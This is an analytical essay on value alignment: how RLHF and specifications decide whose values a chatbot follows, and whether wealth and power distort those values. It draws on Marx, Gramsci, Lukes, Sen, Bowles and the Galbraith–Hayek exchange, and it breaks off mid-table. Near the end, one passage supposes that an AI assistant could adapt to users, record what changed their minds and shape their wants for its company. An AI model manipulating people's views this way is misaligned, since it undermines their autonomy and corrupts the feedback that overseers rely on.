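# Whose values should an AI system serve when wealth and power shape what people value?

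## How AI systems acquire values, and where someone chooses whose

Value alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions that people disagree about. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the philosopher LaCroix points out that the usual definition does not settle whose values a system should follow. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a household robot that cannot please all five people it serves: two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease.

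If wealth and power have helped shape what people want, an AI system that gave everyone's wishes equal weight could still favour whoever shaped those wishes. To assess this concern, one needs to know how AI systems acquire values and who makes the decisions in that process.

### Preferences, values and norms

A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which a person may state or an observer may infer from a choice. A value is something a person considers good or important, and many preferences follow from it. A norm is a shared rule about how people should behave, which a group upholds through approval and sanction.

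Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what to do about her ageing father. Answer A recommends that he move in with her, and answer B recommends a care home. If she picks A, that is a preference. It may reflect a value, loyalty to family, and that value may reflect a norm, because her neighbours would think badly of a daughter who paid strangers to care for her father. Or she may be unable to afford a care home. A record of her choice would not include the reason for it.

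### Training on preferences

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous quantity of text, from which it learns to predict what comes next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting base model as generally not yet suited to practical applications. The base model tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including abusive ones. Developers then use post-training to steer it towards some kinds of answer and away from others.

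The best-known steering method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on people comparing answers. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert explains that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write a good one, and that many requests have no correct answer that a program could check.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each prompt. The researchers split these rankings into pairs and used them to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would probably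 prefer. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

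which is the same as saying that the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the rewards:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)} = r_A - r_B$$

Adding ten to every reward changes none of the reward model's predictions, so only the differences between rewards have meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls the reward model a proxy and warns against reading it as an absolute measurement.

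If 100 raters compare the two answers about the ageing father and 58 choose A, the reward gap that best fits the pooled data is ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Pooling would give the same gap whether all 100 raters were torn and leaned slightly towards A, or 58 were firmly for family care and 42 firmly against it.

Training against the reward can then widen the majority's lead. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.32/\beta}$. A model that initially gave each answer half the time would then give A 58% of the time at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1. Real answers can mention both options, and raters may reward that, but the formula does not guarantee that answers will reflect the views of the 42% who preferred B.

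Newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but someone still has to provide those comparisons.

### Six points of choice

Someone decides whose values count, deliberately or by default, at six points: choosing the training text, choosing the raters, instructing them, writing the specification, setting the rule for combining judgments, and deploying the system.

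Developers first choose the text that a model learns from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical mix of 80% web pages, 10% code, 5% books and papers and 5% curated material. Developers filter this text by language and for toxicity, then give some subjects extra weight. People who write a lot online in a language the developer keeps therefore supply more of the text than others do. Even well-meant filtering can skew the result. Ouyang and colleagues cite evidence that reducing toxicity can make a model worse at handling text from under-represented groups.

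The selection is more visible with raters. OpenAI hired its contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and screened them partly on how often they agreed with its researchers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that 53% of these contractors were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, and that three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that doing a paid job for OpenAI also influenced the contractors' preferences. For an early version of Claude, Anthropic used workers in the United States, 68% of them White, and did not filter them for agreement.

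The employer also writes the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, because they wrote the guidance and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors to prioritize helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Anthropic's researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

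Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that such differences reflect three conceptions of what raters are for. Raters may extend the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to decide, supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes, or hold some authority of their own as a representative sample of the public. These conceptions call for different designs. A developer that wants its own judgment extended can reasonably overrule a rater who disagrees, but overruling a representative of the public defeats the purpose. Coyne warns most sharply about companies that advertise independent human judgment while keeping the final decision, because responsibility then appears to pass to raters who never had control.

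AI systems increasingly compare outputs in place of human raters. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from the same course, attributes the shift to lower cost, greater speed and models good enough to produce reliable data. In one version, Constitutional AI, a model judges outputs against written principles, so influence passes from the raters to the people who write the principles. These are usually the developer's staff, although in one variant an outside body chooses the principles. A written specification can also serve as public policy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's specification a formal framework for model behaviour. However, *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) notes that models commonly fail to follow their constitutions.

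Then someone has to combine the judgments. In the InstructGPT project, a single contractor labelled most comparisons to save money, though any two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. One reward model was trained on all their labels, including conflicting ones. A developer could instead collect several judgments on each pair and record the majority's choice or the percentage on each side, or give some groups extra weight. Doing none of these is also a choice, since it can give some people more influence than others. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe a hypothetical assistant that learns from past reviews at a large academic conference. If every review counts equally, people who write many reviews have more influence, and they tend to be senior researchers, people at leading institutions and native speakers of English.

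Deployment brings in more people. An earlier version of OpenAI's specification ranked the company's rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build on the model, then the user's, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. That order leaves out people who are affected by the system but don't use it. LaCroix counts them, along with developers and users, among the "principals", the people whose interests a system might serve. Use also influences training. InstructGPT learned from prompts sent by customers, whom OpenAI had drawn from a waitlist that began with its own employees. In the conference example, reviewers who get good help use the assistant more and so generate more data in their own style. Under the slides' assumptions, a 10% head start grows to 40% after 15 rounds. These figures are illustrative, not measured,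 but they show how a small imbalance could grow without anyone intending it.

Outsiders can see little of this process. Chalkidis searched the public documentation of six model families from five companies for answers to ten questions, such as who had set the objectives and how the company had recruited raters. Nearly all the developers aimed at some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but it was often unclear who had chosen those aims. Disclosure also shrank over time. OpenAI described its raters for InstructGPT but not for GPT-4 or its successors. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models.

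### What an AI could align with

After deciding whose values count, a developer must still decide what the AI should follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possibilities: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He mostly considers the simple case of one person and one AI, so the earlier example of the woman with the ageing father applies here too.

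If a user asked for the cheapest care home, an AI that followed her instructions would find the cheapest, however squalid, while one that followed her intentions would understand that she meant the cheapest decent one. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on getting AI systems to do what people mean, but he notes that people can intend harm or base their intentions on false information.

Revealed preferences are those a person's behaviour shows. They are attractive in practice because behaviour is observable and an AI could respond to it without waiting for orders. But many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour, and everyday choices are weak evidence of what someone would want in an emergency. Gabriel's deeper objections concern whether such preferences should have authority over what an AI does. People want things that harm them, and they have preferences, some of them malicious,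 about how others should live. People with few options may also stop wanting what they cannot have. If a woman who has never been able to pay for help no longer thinks of wanting it, an AI that followed her preferences would help to keep her without it. Gabriel concludes that an AI guided by such preferences could act on data that is "heavily compromised and reflects entrenched discrimination".

Informed preferences are what a person would want if she were rational and knew the facts. Using them as the target removes some mistakes, but it requires letting someone correct the data on what she wants. A well-informed person can also still have cruel or self-destructive aims. Her interests are what is objectively good for her, such as health, security, autonomy and close relationships. Gabriel finds less disagreement about these than about what it is rational to want. But it might be in her interest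 to take her father's savings, even though she has no right to them. Knowing their interests is not enough to decide how to divide benefits between her and her father.

An AI aligned with the last target, values, does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Gabriel favours this target because it can combine a person's wishes with limits on harm, and can account for justice, animals and future generations. He grants that in practice developers can align an AI only with beliefs about value, and that someone must still choose among those beliefs. He proposes looking for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair. Because society may define what the AI ought to do, this target includes social norms as well as personal values, so choosing it does not by itself remove the influence of those who shape the norms.

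### What alignment researchers have meant by values

In practice, much of the research has settled for preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues audited 94 papers from 2016 to 2024. They started with four heavily cited papers, including one by Ouyang and colleagues, and gathered 576 papers on value alignment that cited them. They sorted these by citation count and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two of five co-authors read each of the remaining 94 and answered a fixed set of questions about it.

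| Finding | Share of papers | Readers' agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Names no group whose values it means | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Several of these scores are weak. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the rows of their reliability table average about 70%, and they did not resolve every dispute. Kappa falls when nearly all papers get the same answer, so the 0.30 for unnamed groups is less damaging than it looks. The 79% is less reliable, because the readers disagreed about one paper in four. Their agreement on whether a paper treats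 values as static was little better than chance.

The 82% also depends on how the papers were sampled. All four starting papers are about learning from human preferences or feedback, and papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. The figure therefore describes that line of research better than it describes alignment research as a whole, though that line did produce RLHF.

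## The argument that wealth and power impose values unequally

Gabriel's worry about preferences concerned people with few options, who may stop wanting what they cannot have. A broader argument applies to nearly everyone. It holds that wealth and power affect what a whole society comes to value, and that an AI system trained on the results will help the wealthy and powerful to stay where they are. In full it runs:

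1. People form their values socially, learning them from parents, schools, churches, employers, friends and the media. (Causal)
2. Some people have far more influence over values than others, because they own the media, fund the schools, do the hiring or make the laws. (Causal)
3. People with that influence tend to spread norms that protect their own position, whether or not they mean to, and many others adopt those norms. (Causal)
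4. Value learning takes as its target the values that people hold when the training happens. (Causal)
5. An AI system aligned with those values therefore helps to entrench the position of the people who had most influence over them. (Causal, from 1 to 4)
6. AI systems should not help to entrench an advantage of that kind. (Normative)
7. Developers should therefore not treat people's present preferences as a sufficient guide to what an AI system ought to do. (Normative, from 5 and 6)

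People who make the argument often stop at the fifth step, but the rest isn't obvious. A conservative could accept that established families and firms spread a society's norms, and think this is a good way to pass on what the society has learned. The sixth step also leaves open whether the values themselves are mistaken. For example, a norm against theft protects people who own a great deal, but people who own very little also have reason to keep it. One can object to an AI system's effect on who holds power without making the more contested claim that an unequal origin discredits a value.

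The argument depends most on the third causal step. A newspaper's owner may not persuade its readers, and persuading them to admire thrift may not protect the owner's fortune. The fourth step fits training on raters' comparisons better than training on a specification that the developer's staff wrote. The staff also acquired their values socially, but the argument then concerns the influences on a small group of employees. The fifth step assumes that people take enough notice of AI systems for the answers to matter.

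### A union vote before and after a campaign

Suppose a town has 100 adults, 80 of them workers and 20 managers. An AI developer asks each of them which of two answers they prefer on whether the local factory should have a union. At first 56 workers and 2 managers prefer the answer in favour, or 58% of the adults. The factory's owner then campaigns against the union, holding meetings in working hours and sponsoring the football club. Half of the workers who had supported the union change their minds, and nobody else does.

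| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in favour, out of 80 | 56 | 28 |
| Managers in favour, out of 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole town in favour | 58% | 30% |
| Reward gap, pro-union minus anti-union answer | +0.32 | −0.85 |
| Pro-union answers after training, β = 1 | 58% | 30% |
| Pro-union answers after training, β = 0.1 | 96% | 0.02% |

The reward gap after the campaign is ln(0.30/0.70). The last two rows use the same training assumptions as the example of the ageing father, and β is again the strength of the drift penalty.

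Every vote counts equally in both columns. The owner did not bribe a rater, edit a specification or speak to the developer. Now suppose that the campaign never happened, and that the developer produced the same fall in support by counting each manager's original vote *w* times. Then

$$\frac{56 + 2w}{80 + 20w} = 0.30$$

which gives *w* = 8. Few people would call a poll fair if each manager had eight votes. The campaign has the same effect on the reward gap, and nothing in the second set of comparisons would reveal it. Leaving out the managers would not undo the effect either. Support among workers alone falls from 70% to 35%, so a reward model trained only on workers would now favour the anti-union answer as well, with a gap of −0.62.

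The arithmetic doesn't show whether the owner did anything wrong. Some of the 28 converts may have learned something true, such as that the factory would close if wages rose, which would change their beliefs but not their values. Others may have come to feel loyal to the firm, which is a change of values. Others may still want a union but be afraid to say so. All three groups would give the developer the same comparison.

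A chatbot can later entrench the campaign's effect on opinion, even if the owner has stopped paying for the meetings. A worker who starts at the factory in five years and asks it about unions may get an answer that reflects opinion just after the campaign.

### Ruling ideas and consent

According to Bénabou's *Joseph Schumpeter Lecture*, the Enlightenment philosopher Destutt de Tracy coined the word *ideology* for a new science of ideas that would unify the social, political and moral sciences. The word took on a more negative meaning from Marx and Engels onwards. Today it usually refers to a system of beliefs that a group maintains rigidly while denying some of reality, a condition known as false consciousness.

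The second and third premises draw mainly on *The German Ideology*, a manuscript that Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845–46 and that was first published in full in 1932. Marx and Engels argue that a class that controls material production also controls "the means of mental production", and that people who lack those means mostly take their ideas from people who have them. Their example is a country where the king, aristocracy and bourgeoisie are struggling for control. Because these groups share power, the separation of powers becomes the leading political doctrine, and people come to regard it as an eternal law.

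Marx also explains why such ideas rarely look partisan. A class that wants to replace the one above it needs allies, so it has to present its own interest as everybody's. Aristocrats had spoken of honour and loyalty, and the bourgeoisie spoke of freedom and equality. Marx grants that the claim is partly true at first, because a rising class shares many interests with other excluded classes and its victory lets some of their members rise too. Their interests diverge once it rules. If he is right, the most widely accepted values could be the ones that most deserve suspicion, and wide agreement raises an answer's score in a reward model. But freedom and equality are also the values people most often appeal to when they criticise the rich, so a norm need not keep serving the interest of the class that first promoted it.

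The weak point in this argument is the step from owning the press to being believed. Marx calls it self-evident that a ruling class also rules as "producers of ideas". Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist who wrote his *Prison Notebooks* in Mussolini's jails, said more about how this happens. He used the word *hegemony* to mean dominance that rests largely on consent rather than force. Churches, schools, courts and newspapers teach the ruling class's outlook until people take it for common sense and see the existing order as natural. Gramsci thought opponents could contest this by patiently building a culture and a set of intellectuals of their own. On his account, values at any given moment are the unfinished result of a struggle. The date of the training data therefore matters for value learning, because a model preserves whatever balance the struggle had reached by then.

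In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political sociologist Steven Lukes argued that power has three dimensions, which a factory owner who opposes a union can illustrate. In the first, the owner wins an open vote on the union. In the second, the owner keeps the question off every agenda, so no vote takes place. In the third, the owner influences what the workers want, so they make no demand and an observer sees no conflict. Research that counts who wins disputes would miss this third dimension, and so would a method that infers people's values from their choices.

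This kind of influence is hard to prove. If nobody complains, an observer needs some other reason to think that the workers would have wanted a union had the owner left them alone. Lukes appealed to their real interests, but critics object that this lets a theorist overrule people who are content. The political scientist James C. Scott raised a different doubt, that people with little power often pretend to agree in public and say something else among themselves. A paid rater whose employer can see the ratings might do the same. The ratings would then be a poor record of the rater's values because the rater was hiding them, which is a simpler explanation than hegemony.

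### Wants that shrink to fit

People's values can be influenced without a message. Elster's *Sour grapes* (1983, online 2016) starts from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asks why satisfying wants should be the criterion of justice and social choice when the wants may come from a process that "preempts the choice". A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants would find no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, because the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so because he is sure he will not get them, so it would be circular to justify the exclusion by citing his distaste.

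Elster calls wants of this kind adaptive preferences. The fox has learned nothing new about the grapes, unlike someone who tries them and dislikes them, and it has not set out to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist does.

In the 1980s, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that people who live with lasting deprivation often limit their desires to what seems feasible, so measuring how well their desires are satisfied makes their lives look better than they are. He cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta in which widows reported far less illness than widowers, although widows were generally more deprived. Sen's argument implies that the less a group has, the more its stated wants are likely to understate what it lacks. An AI system that served everyone's stated wants equally well would therefore tend to do least for the people with the most to gain.

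Adaptation is a second way to support the third premise of the numbered argument. Suppose the factory's owner never holds a meeting but has dismissed every organiser for thirty years. Workers who have watched this may lose interest in unions even if no one has told them that unions are bad. People who decide which jobs, houses and schools a town will have influence what its residents want, even if they publish nothing. But people can also adapt to age, illness or the weather, and in those cases no one gains an advantage that an AI system could entrench. An adaptive preference supports the argument only if somebody's power explains why the option was missing.

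### What economists add

Economists long took wants as given. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel quote Milton Friedman's view that the formation of wants is a matter for psychologists. They reply that nobody can properly compare the welfare that different economic systems produce without studying how people's wants form.

Bowles (1998) develops that reply in *Endogenous Preferences*. A preference is endogenous if it depends on the institutions that an economist is trying to evaluate. Bowles argues that when a policy changes preferences, an economist who treats them as fixed cannot accurately predict the policy's consequences or coherently evaluate them. In the factory example, going without a union disappoints 58 people by the town's preferences before the campaign and 30 by its preferences afterwards. Someone has to decide which set of preferences counts, because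 the preferences themselves don't settle it.

Bowles also criticises earlier writers, most of whom assumed that an economy and its values would match without explaining how. He proposes five mechanisms. Markets change how people see a choice, so they may choose differently even when their options are the same. Pay can alter people's own motives for doing a task. Institutions determine who meets whom and who can punish whom, and so affect which norms survive. The work people do affects their outlook, and economic life influences how they raise and school their children. Bowles finds most of these effects plausible, but admits that few have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic.

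Part of Bowles's account closely fits the factory. A contract can fix an employee's hours and wage, but it cannot fully specify effort, which depends partly on the employee's work ethic or sense of alienation. An employer therefore has a motive to influence what its staff value, and a long-lasting job provides the opportunity. Bowles gives the example of paternalistic policies in firms that offer lifetime employment. But he also notes that feminist values spread rapidly as more women took paid work. Employers presumably hired women for their labour, and doing so weakened norms that had favoured men. So economic institutions can change values in ways that work against a dominant group's interests as well as in ways that serve them.

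A non-Marxist version of the argument comes from the economics of the Chicago school. In the 1970s Gary Becker and George Stigler compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, permanent and the same for everyone, and denied that one needed to credit advertising with changing them. Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, gave past experience and social influence a much larger part. Altman (2018), in *Extending the theoretical lenses of behavioral economics through the sociological prisms*, summarises the revised theory as

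$$\text{Choice} = f(\text{price}, \text{income}, P, S)$$

Here *P* is personal capital, the stock of a person's own past consumption and experience, and *S* is social capital, the accumulated influence of peers and others in the person's network. People have less control over *S* than over *P*, because it depends largely on what others do. In this theory, a campaign like the factory owner's would work by changing *S*. Becker still supposed that everyone has the same preferences beneath these influences. Those shared preferences would provide a fixed standard for judging the campaign, which Bowles's account lacks, but nobody can observe them directly.

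Etzioni (2000), in *Social Norms*, cites the chapter on norms in Becker's book for the idea that rational elites may bring about the selection of a society's rules even if most people never deliberate about them. Other economists have gone further and modelled rulers who invest in spreading religion because they profit from it. In these models, moral subjects trade more, and subjects who think their ruler legitimate resist less and cost less to tax. The models include the third premise without any class struggle. They also allow subjects to gain from the extra trade while the ruler becomes harder to remove, so a norm that benefits everyone can also entrench a ruler.

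Etzioni explains why influence of this kind is hard to detect afterwards. An Orthodox Jewish butcher who sold pork to his community would lose his customers overnight, but that threat hardly explains his conduct, because he isn't tempted to sell pork. He has internalised the norm and now wants to obey it. If he merely feared his neighbours, he would look for chances to break the rule unseen. A secret ballot could similarly separate the factory's frightened workers from its converted ones. Workers who had only been afraid would go back to voting as they did before, while the converts would keep the views the campaign gave them.

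The same literature contains two objections to the third premise. Etzioni reports the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's study of Shasta County, California, where rural residents' informal norms consistently seemed to increase the welfare of the group as a whole. But Ellickson's hypothesis covers only close-knit groups, which by his definition have widely spread informal power, so it has little bearing on a town with one large employer. The other objection concerns the family. In *Economic Imperialism*, an Acton Institute interview, Becker ranked the family first in transmitting values, with churches and schools also significant. Poor people raise children too, so influence over values may be much more evenly spread than ownership of newspapers. A defender of the argument can answer that parents got their own norms from somewhere, and that schools and employers reward some of those norms more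 than others. How much of the objection remains depends on evidence about how far wealth and power shape what people value.

### Shaping that nobody intended

Powerful people sometimes impose values on others deliberately. In a comment on a LessWrong post by AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann about when changes in people's values are legitimate, one reader worried that selfish and powerful actors had caused much of the past change in values for their own ends. The commenter's examples were jingoism, which power-hungry leaders stir up, and the desire for career success, which the commenter thought employers had partly instilled, since money and enjoyment of the work could not fully explain it. Someone replied in agreement, but added that this history has also affected what people value and are able to know when they ask which changes were legitimate. Because they cannot escape that influence,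 they can only look for processes that might take them beyond their current ideology.

The commenter's two examples differ in intent. Leaders who stir up enthusiasm for war generally intend to change minds. An employer who promotes people for staying late may have no opinion about what its staff should value, but may still end up with staff who value long hours.

Bowles describes several ways this could happen. One is the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory that people try to make their opinions consistent with what they do. A factory worker who becomes a foreman now gives orders instead of taking them, finds that this clashes with opinions he formed on the shop floor, and soon adopts the opinions of other foremen. In an experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke, people spent less than four hours on assigned tasks, during which the researchers never mentioned family or society. Yet their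 attitudes changed, including their beliefs about how to organise a work group and their abstract values concerning the individual and society. Bowles reports that, where studies exist, other influences look at least as powerful as advertising or political and religious indoctrination, though he does not dismiss these.

People can also adopt the values of the wealthy out of admiration. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, Veblen describes how the highest class, which has no superiors to please, settles the form of good manners, which the classes below then follow. These manners display distance from productive work, and common people read a gentleman's assurance as a sign of superior worth. They thus adopt a standard by which their own labour counts against them, without any gentleman having to argue for it. The people at the top may also believe the ideas that favour them. In Marx's account,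 most of the ruling class are too busy to invent illusions about themselves and receive them from the few members who think for a living.

Whether it matters that someone intended to shape people's values depends on the objection in the sixth premise. If the objection is that an AI system would entrench an unfair advantage, intention doesn't matter. If the objection is that someone manipulated people, then perhaps no one did anything wrong when the shaping was unintended, and the argument covers far fewer values than it first seemed to.

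Dropping intention also makes the third premise harder to defend. A deliberate campaign favours its sponsor because the sponsor designed it to. Without a designer, there has to be another reason why the norms that spread would suit the powerful. Their usefulness to the powerful is not enough to explain why they spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* points out that even when a norm serves a social goal, it usually did not emerge for that reason. A norm may persist because of a function it serves, but many inefficient and widely unpopular norms also persist.

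A defender of the argument could instead appeal to selection. Opinions that suit owners may last longer without anyone planning it, because newspapers that offend their advertisers lose money and employees who voice unwelcome opinions miss promotion. This is plausible, but under selection, norms should match the interests of the powerful less closely than they would under deliberate imposition, and many surviving norms should do the powerful no good.

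Finally, suppose the factory's owner has never thought about the union but prefers agreeable people when choosing foremen. Workers who hope for promotion become more agreeable, and over some years 28 of the 56 union supporters among them come to think the union is unnecessary. The reward gap falls to −0.85, as it did after the campaign. A law against anti-union campaigns would not have prevented this change, and a developer who searched the town for propaganda would find none.

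## The view that AI should serve the values people now have

On this view, an AI system should serve the values people hold now, wherever those values came from. A developer who learned how the factory's owner had influenced the town could do nothing about it. Someone who takes this view can accept every causal premise of the numbered argument, including the claim that the system will help to entrench the owner's position. They reject the conclusion, usually because they think any alternative would give someone a more dangerous kind of power.

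### Respect, and who certifies a value as distorted

Suppose one of the 28 workers who turned against the union asks a chatbot to help him write to the local newspaper. If the chatbot waters down his letter because his opinion came from the owner's campaign, it treats the opinion as a product of the campaign rather than as his own view. His colleagues who still want a union also got their opinion from somewhere, perhaps from their parents or an organiser. If having a social origin disqualified a value, an AI system would have hardly any values left to serve, and the critic's own values would be disqualified too.

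This argument from respect is a good reason for the chatbot to help with the letter. It is a weaker justification for a reward model, which pools the man's opinion with other people's to answer somebody else. If a worker asks about unions five years later, answering with the average opinion of his predecessors doesn't show him any particular respect.

The other main argument is that whoever decides which values are distorted could use that judgment to justify coercion. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative freedom, which is the absence of interference by others, from positive freedom, which is being one's own master. The idea of positive freedom can lead people to think that each person has a real self whose wishes differ from the ones he expresses. A ruler who claims to know what the real self wants can then ignore what the person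 says and call the coercion liberation, as Berlin thought rulers had often done.

Governments have often overridden people's values by treating them as a product of illness or oppression. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", whose signs included an obsession with reforming society, and hospitals held them against their will. In 1936 Reza Shah banned the veil in Iran in the name of women's emancipation, and police pulled veils off women in the street.

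But rulers have also justified their actions by citing what people actually said. After German troops entered Austria in 1938, the Nazis held a plebiscite on the annexation and reported that over 99% of voters approved. Anyone who always followed expressed preferences would have had to accept that result. The worst cases also involved police and locked wards, and a developer that reweights some ratings has neither.

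Even an honest developer would make mistakes in deciding whose opinions to discount. After the owner's campaign, 70 of the town's 100 adults preferred the anti-union answer, and 42 of them had preferred it all along. Suppose that 14 of the 28 converts had learned something true about the factory and the owner had misled the other 14. Suppose also that the developer has a test that correctly identifies whether someone was misled 80% of the time. The test would flag about 11 of the 14 people who were misled and about 11 of the 56 who were not, so half the people whose opinions the developer discounted would not have been misled. A developer with its own views on unions could also bias the test, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

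### Galbraith and Hayek on wants that producers create

The economists John Kenneth Galbraith and Friedrich Hayek disagreed about whether the way a want arose can remove the reason to satisfy it. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) asked whether a rich country still urgently needs to produce more goods. He conceded that nobody can prove that envy of a neighbour's new car hurts less than hunger. But he argued that a want cannot be urgent if someone else has to create it, least of all if creating it is part of the process that satisfies it.

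Galbraith imagined a man attacked every morning by demons that make him crave silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. We would have every reason to applaud a search for goods that relieved his cravings. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy the cravings stirred the demons up further, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

Galbraith allowed that there could be an admirable case for satisfying wants with bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins. He objected only to defending production by pointing to wants that production itself creates. He thought it created them passively, when people want what their neighbours have bought, and actively, through advertising. A want that depends on advertising cannot be very urgent, since a hungry man doesn't need to be told that he wants food. Galbraith concluded that economists could no longer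 assume that more output meant more welfare, because wants might simply rise with production.

Hayek replied in 1961, in an article reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025), that the premise was perfectly true but the conclusion was a complete non sequitur. He thought our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest by seeing what people around us enjoy. Nobody wanted literature before it existed, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools deliberately instil such tastes in children, sometimes by employing writers to do it. If learned wants were unimportant, he argued, "the whole cultural achievement of man" would be unimportant too.

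Hayek then accused Galbraith of ambiguity, because phrases such as "production creates the wants" imply, without stating, that producers determine what people want. Hayek agreed that every producer tries to do this, but he argued that success depends on what all the other producers do and on many other influences. Producers' uncoordinated efforts are therefore only one element of the environment in which tastes form. Even if each consumer heard from only one producer, Hayek expected the example of other consumers to have a much stronger effect. He also suspected that the argument was meant to justify coercing people into spending their incomes on things Galbraith approved of.

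Hayek is right that a want can be both learned and important, but his literary example is a weaker answer to the charge of circularity. A publisher who defended printing a novel solely by citing demand that his own advertising had created would be in the same position as Galbraith's man with the demons. Most people would defend Austen's novels by saying that they are good, which doesn't rely on demand for them. The view that AI should serve present values requires that satisfying a want matters whatever created it, and Hayek establishes only that some learned wants are important.

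He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, but he denied that any producer could. The later history of the car industry supports him up to a point. Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* quotes Galbraith's claim in 1967 that the designs of General Motors, which made about half of America's cars, were the current mode rather than a response to it. By 2005 the company had less than half its former market share.

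Yet the customers who left General Motors mostly bought other cars. Suppose two carmakers each run a campaign that adds 0.5 to the log-odds that a person prefers the advertiser's car to its rival's. The two effects cancel. But if each campaign also adds 0.5 to the log-odds that the person prefers a car to a bicycle, those effects add up, and someone who was equally likely to prefer either now has a 73% chance of preferring the car. Competition protects people from influence on questions where the competitors disagree. If every employer in a region would rather not have a union, competition between them does little to protect workers from being influenced against one.

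Hayek's condition would therefore come closest to being met where one producer dominates, or several want the same thing, and where people's friends and neighbours are under the same influence. A producer would also have more influence if it could see which messages work and adjust them. The factory's owner had some of these advantages and still failed to convert half of the union's supporters. An AI company could have more of them. The same assistant might talk to a man, his wife and his colleagues, adapt to each of them and record what changed their minds. If the company then trained its next model on their ratings, that model would be satisfying wants that the last one had helped to create. Rival assistants would limit this, except where their makers' interests coincide, such as on how much people should use AI. How well AI systems persuade is an empirical question, but if they persuade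 well, Hayek's reply gives no reason for confidence.

### Defences of adapted preferences

Adaptive preferences raise the opposite of Galbraith's worry that advertising creates wants, because hardship takes wants away. Several philosophers think other philosophers have been too quick to discount the preferences that remain.

The philosopher Ben Colburn holds that a preference is defective if covert influences formed it, which would apply to the preferences of the agreeable workers whom the owner promoted without thinking about unions. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn fails to show anything wrong with such preferences. Bruckner's own test is whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. By that test, many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, including those of people who have sensibly lost interest in what they can't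 have. He admits that the test needs work, because people can reflect and still endorse something irrational, but requiring them to know everything relevant would ask too much.

A different defence denies that the preferences changed at all. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has written about two Indian women, Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln for very low wages without protest, and Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Nussbaum treats such acceptance as a reason not to base political principles on existing preferences. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, replies that both women were choosing the least bad option they thought they had. She ranks their preferences as follows:

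| Rank | Jayamma | Vasanti |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better job, no frustration | Home, no beatings |
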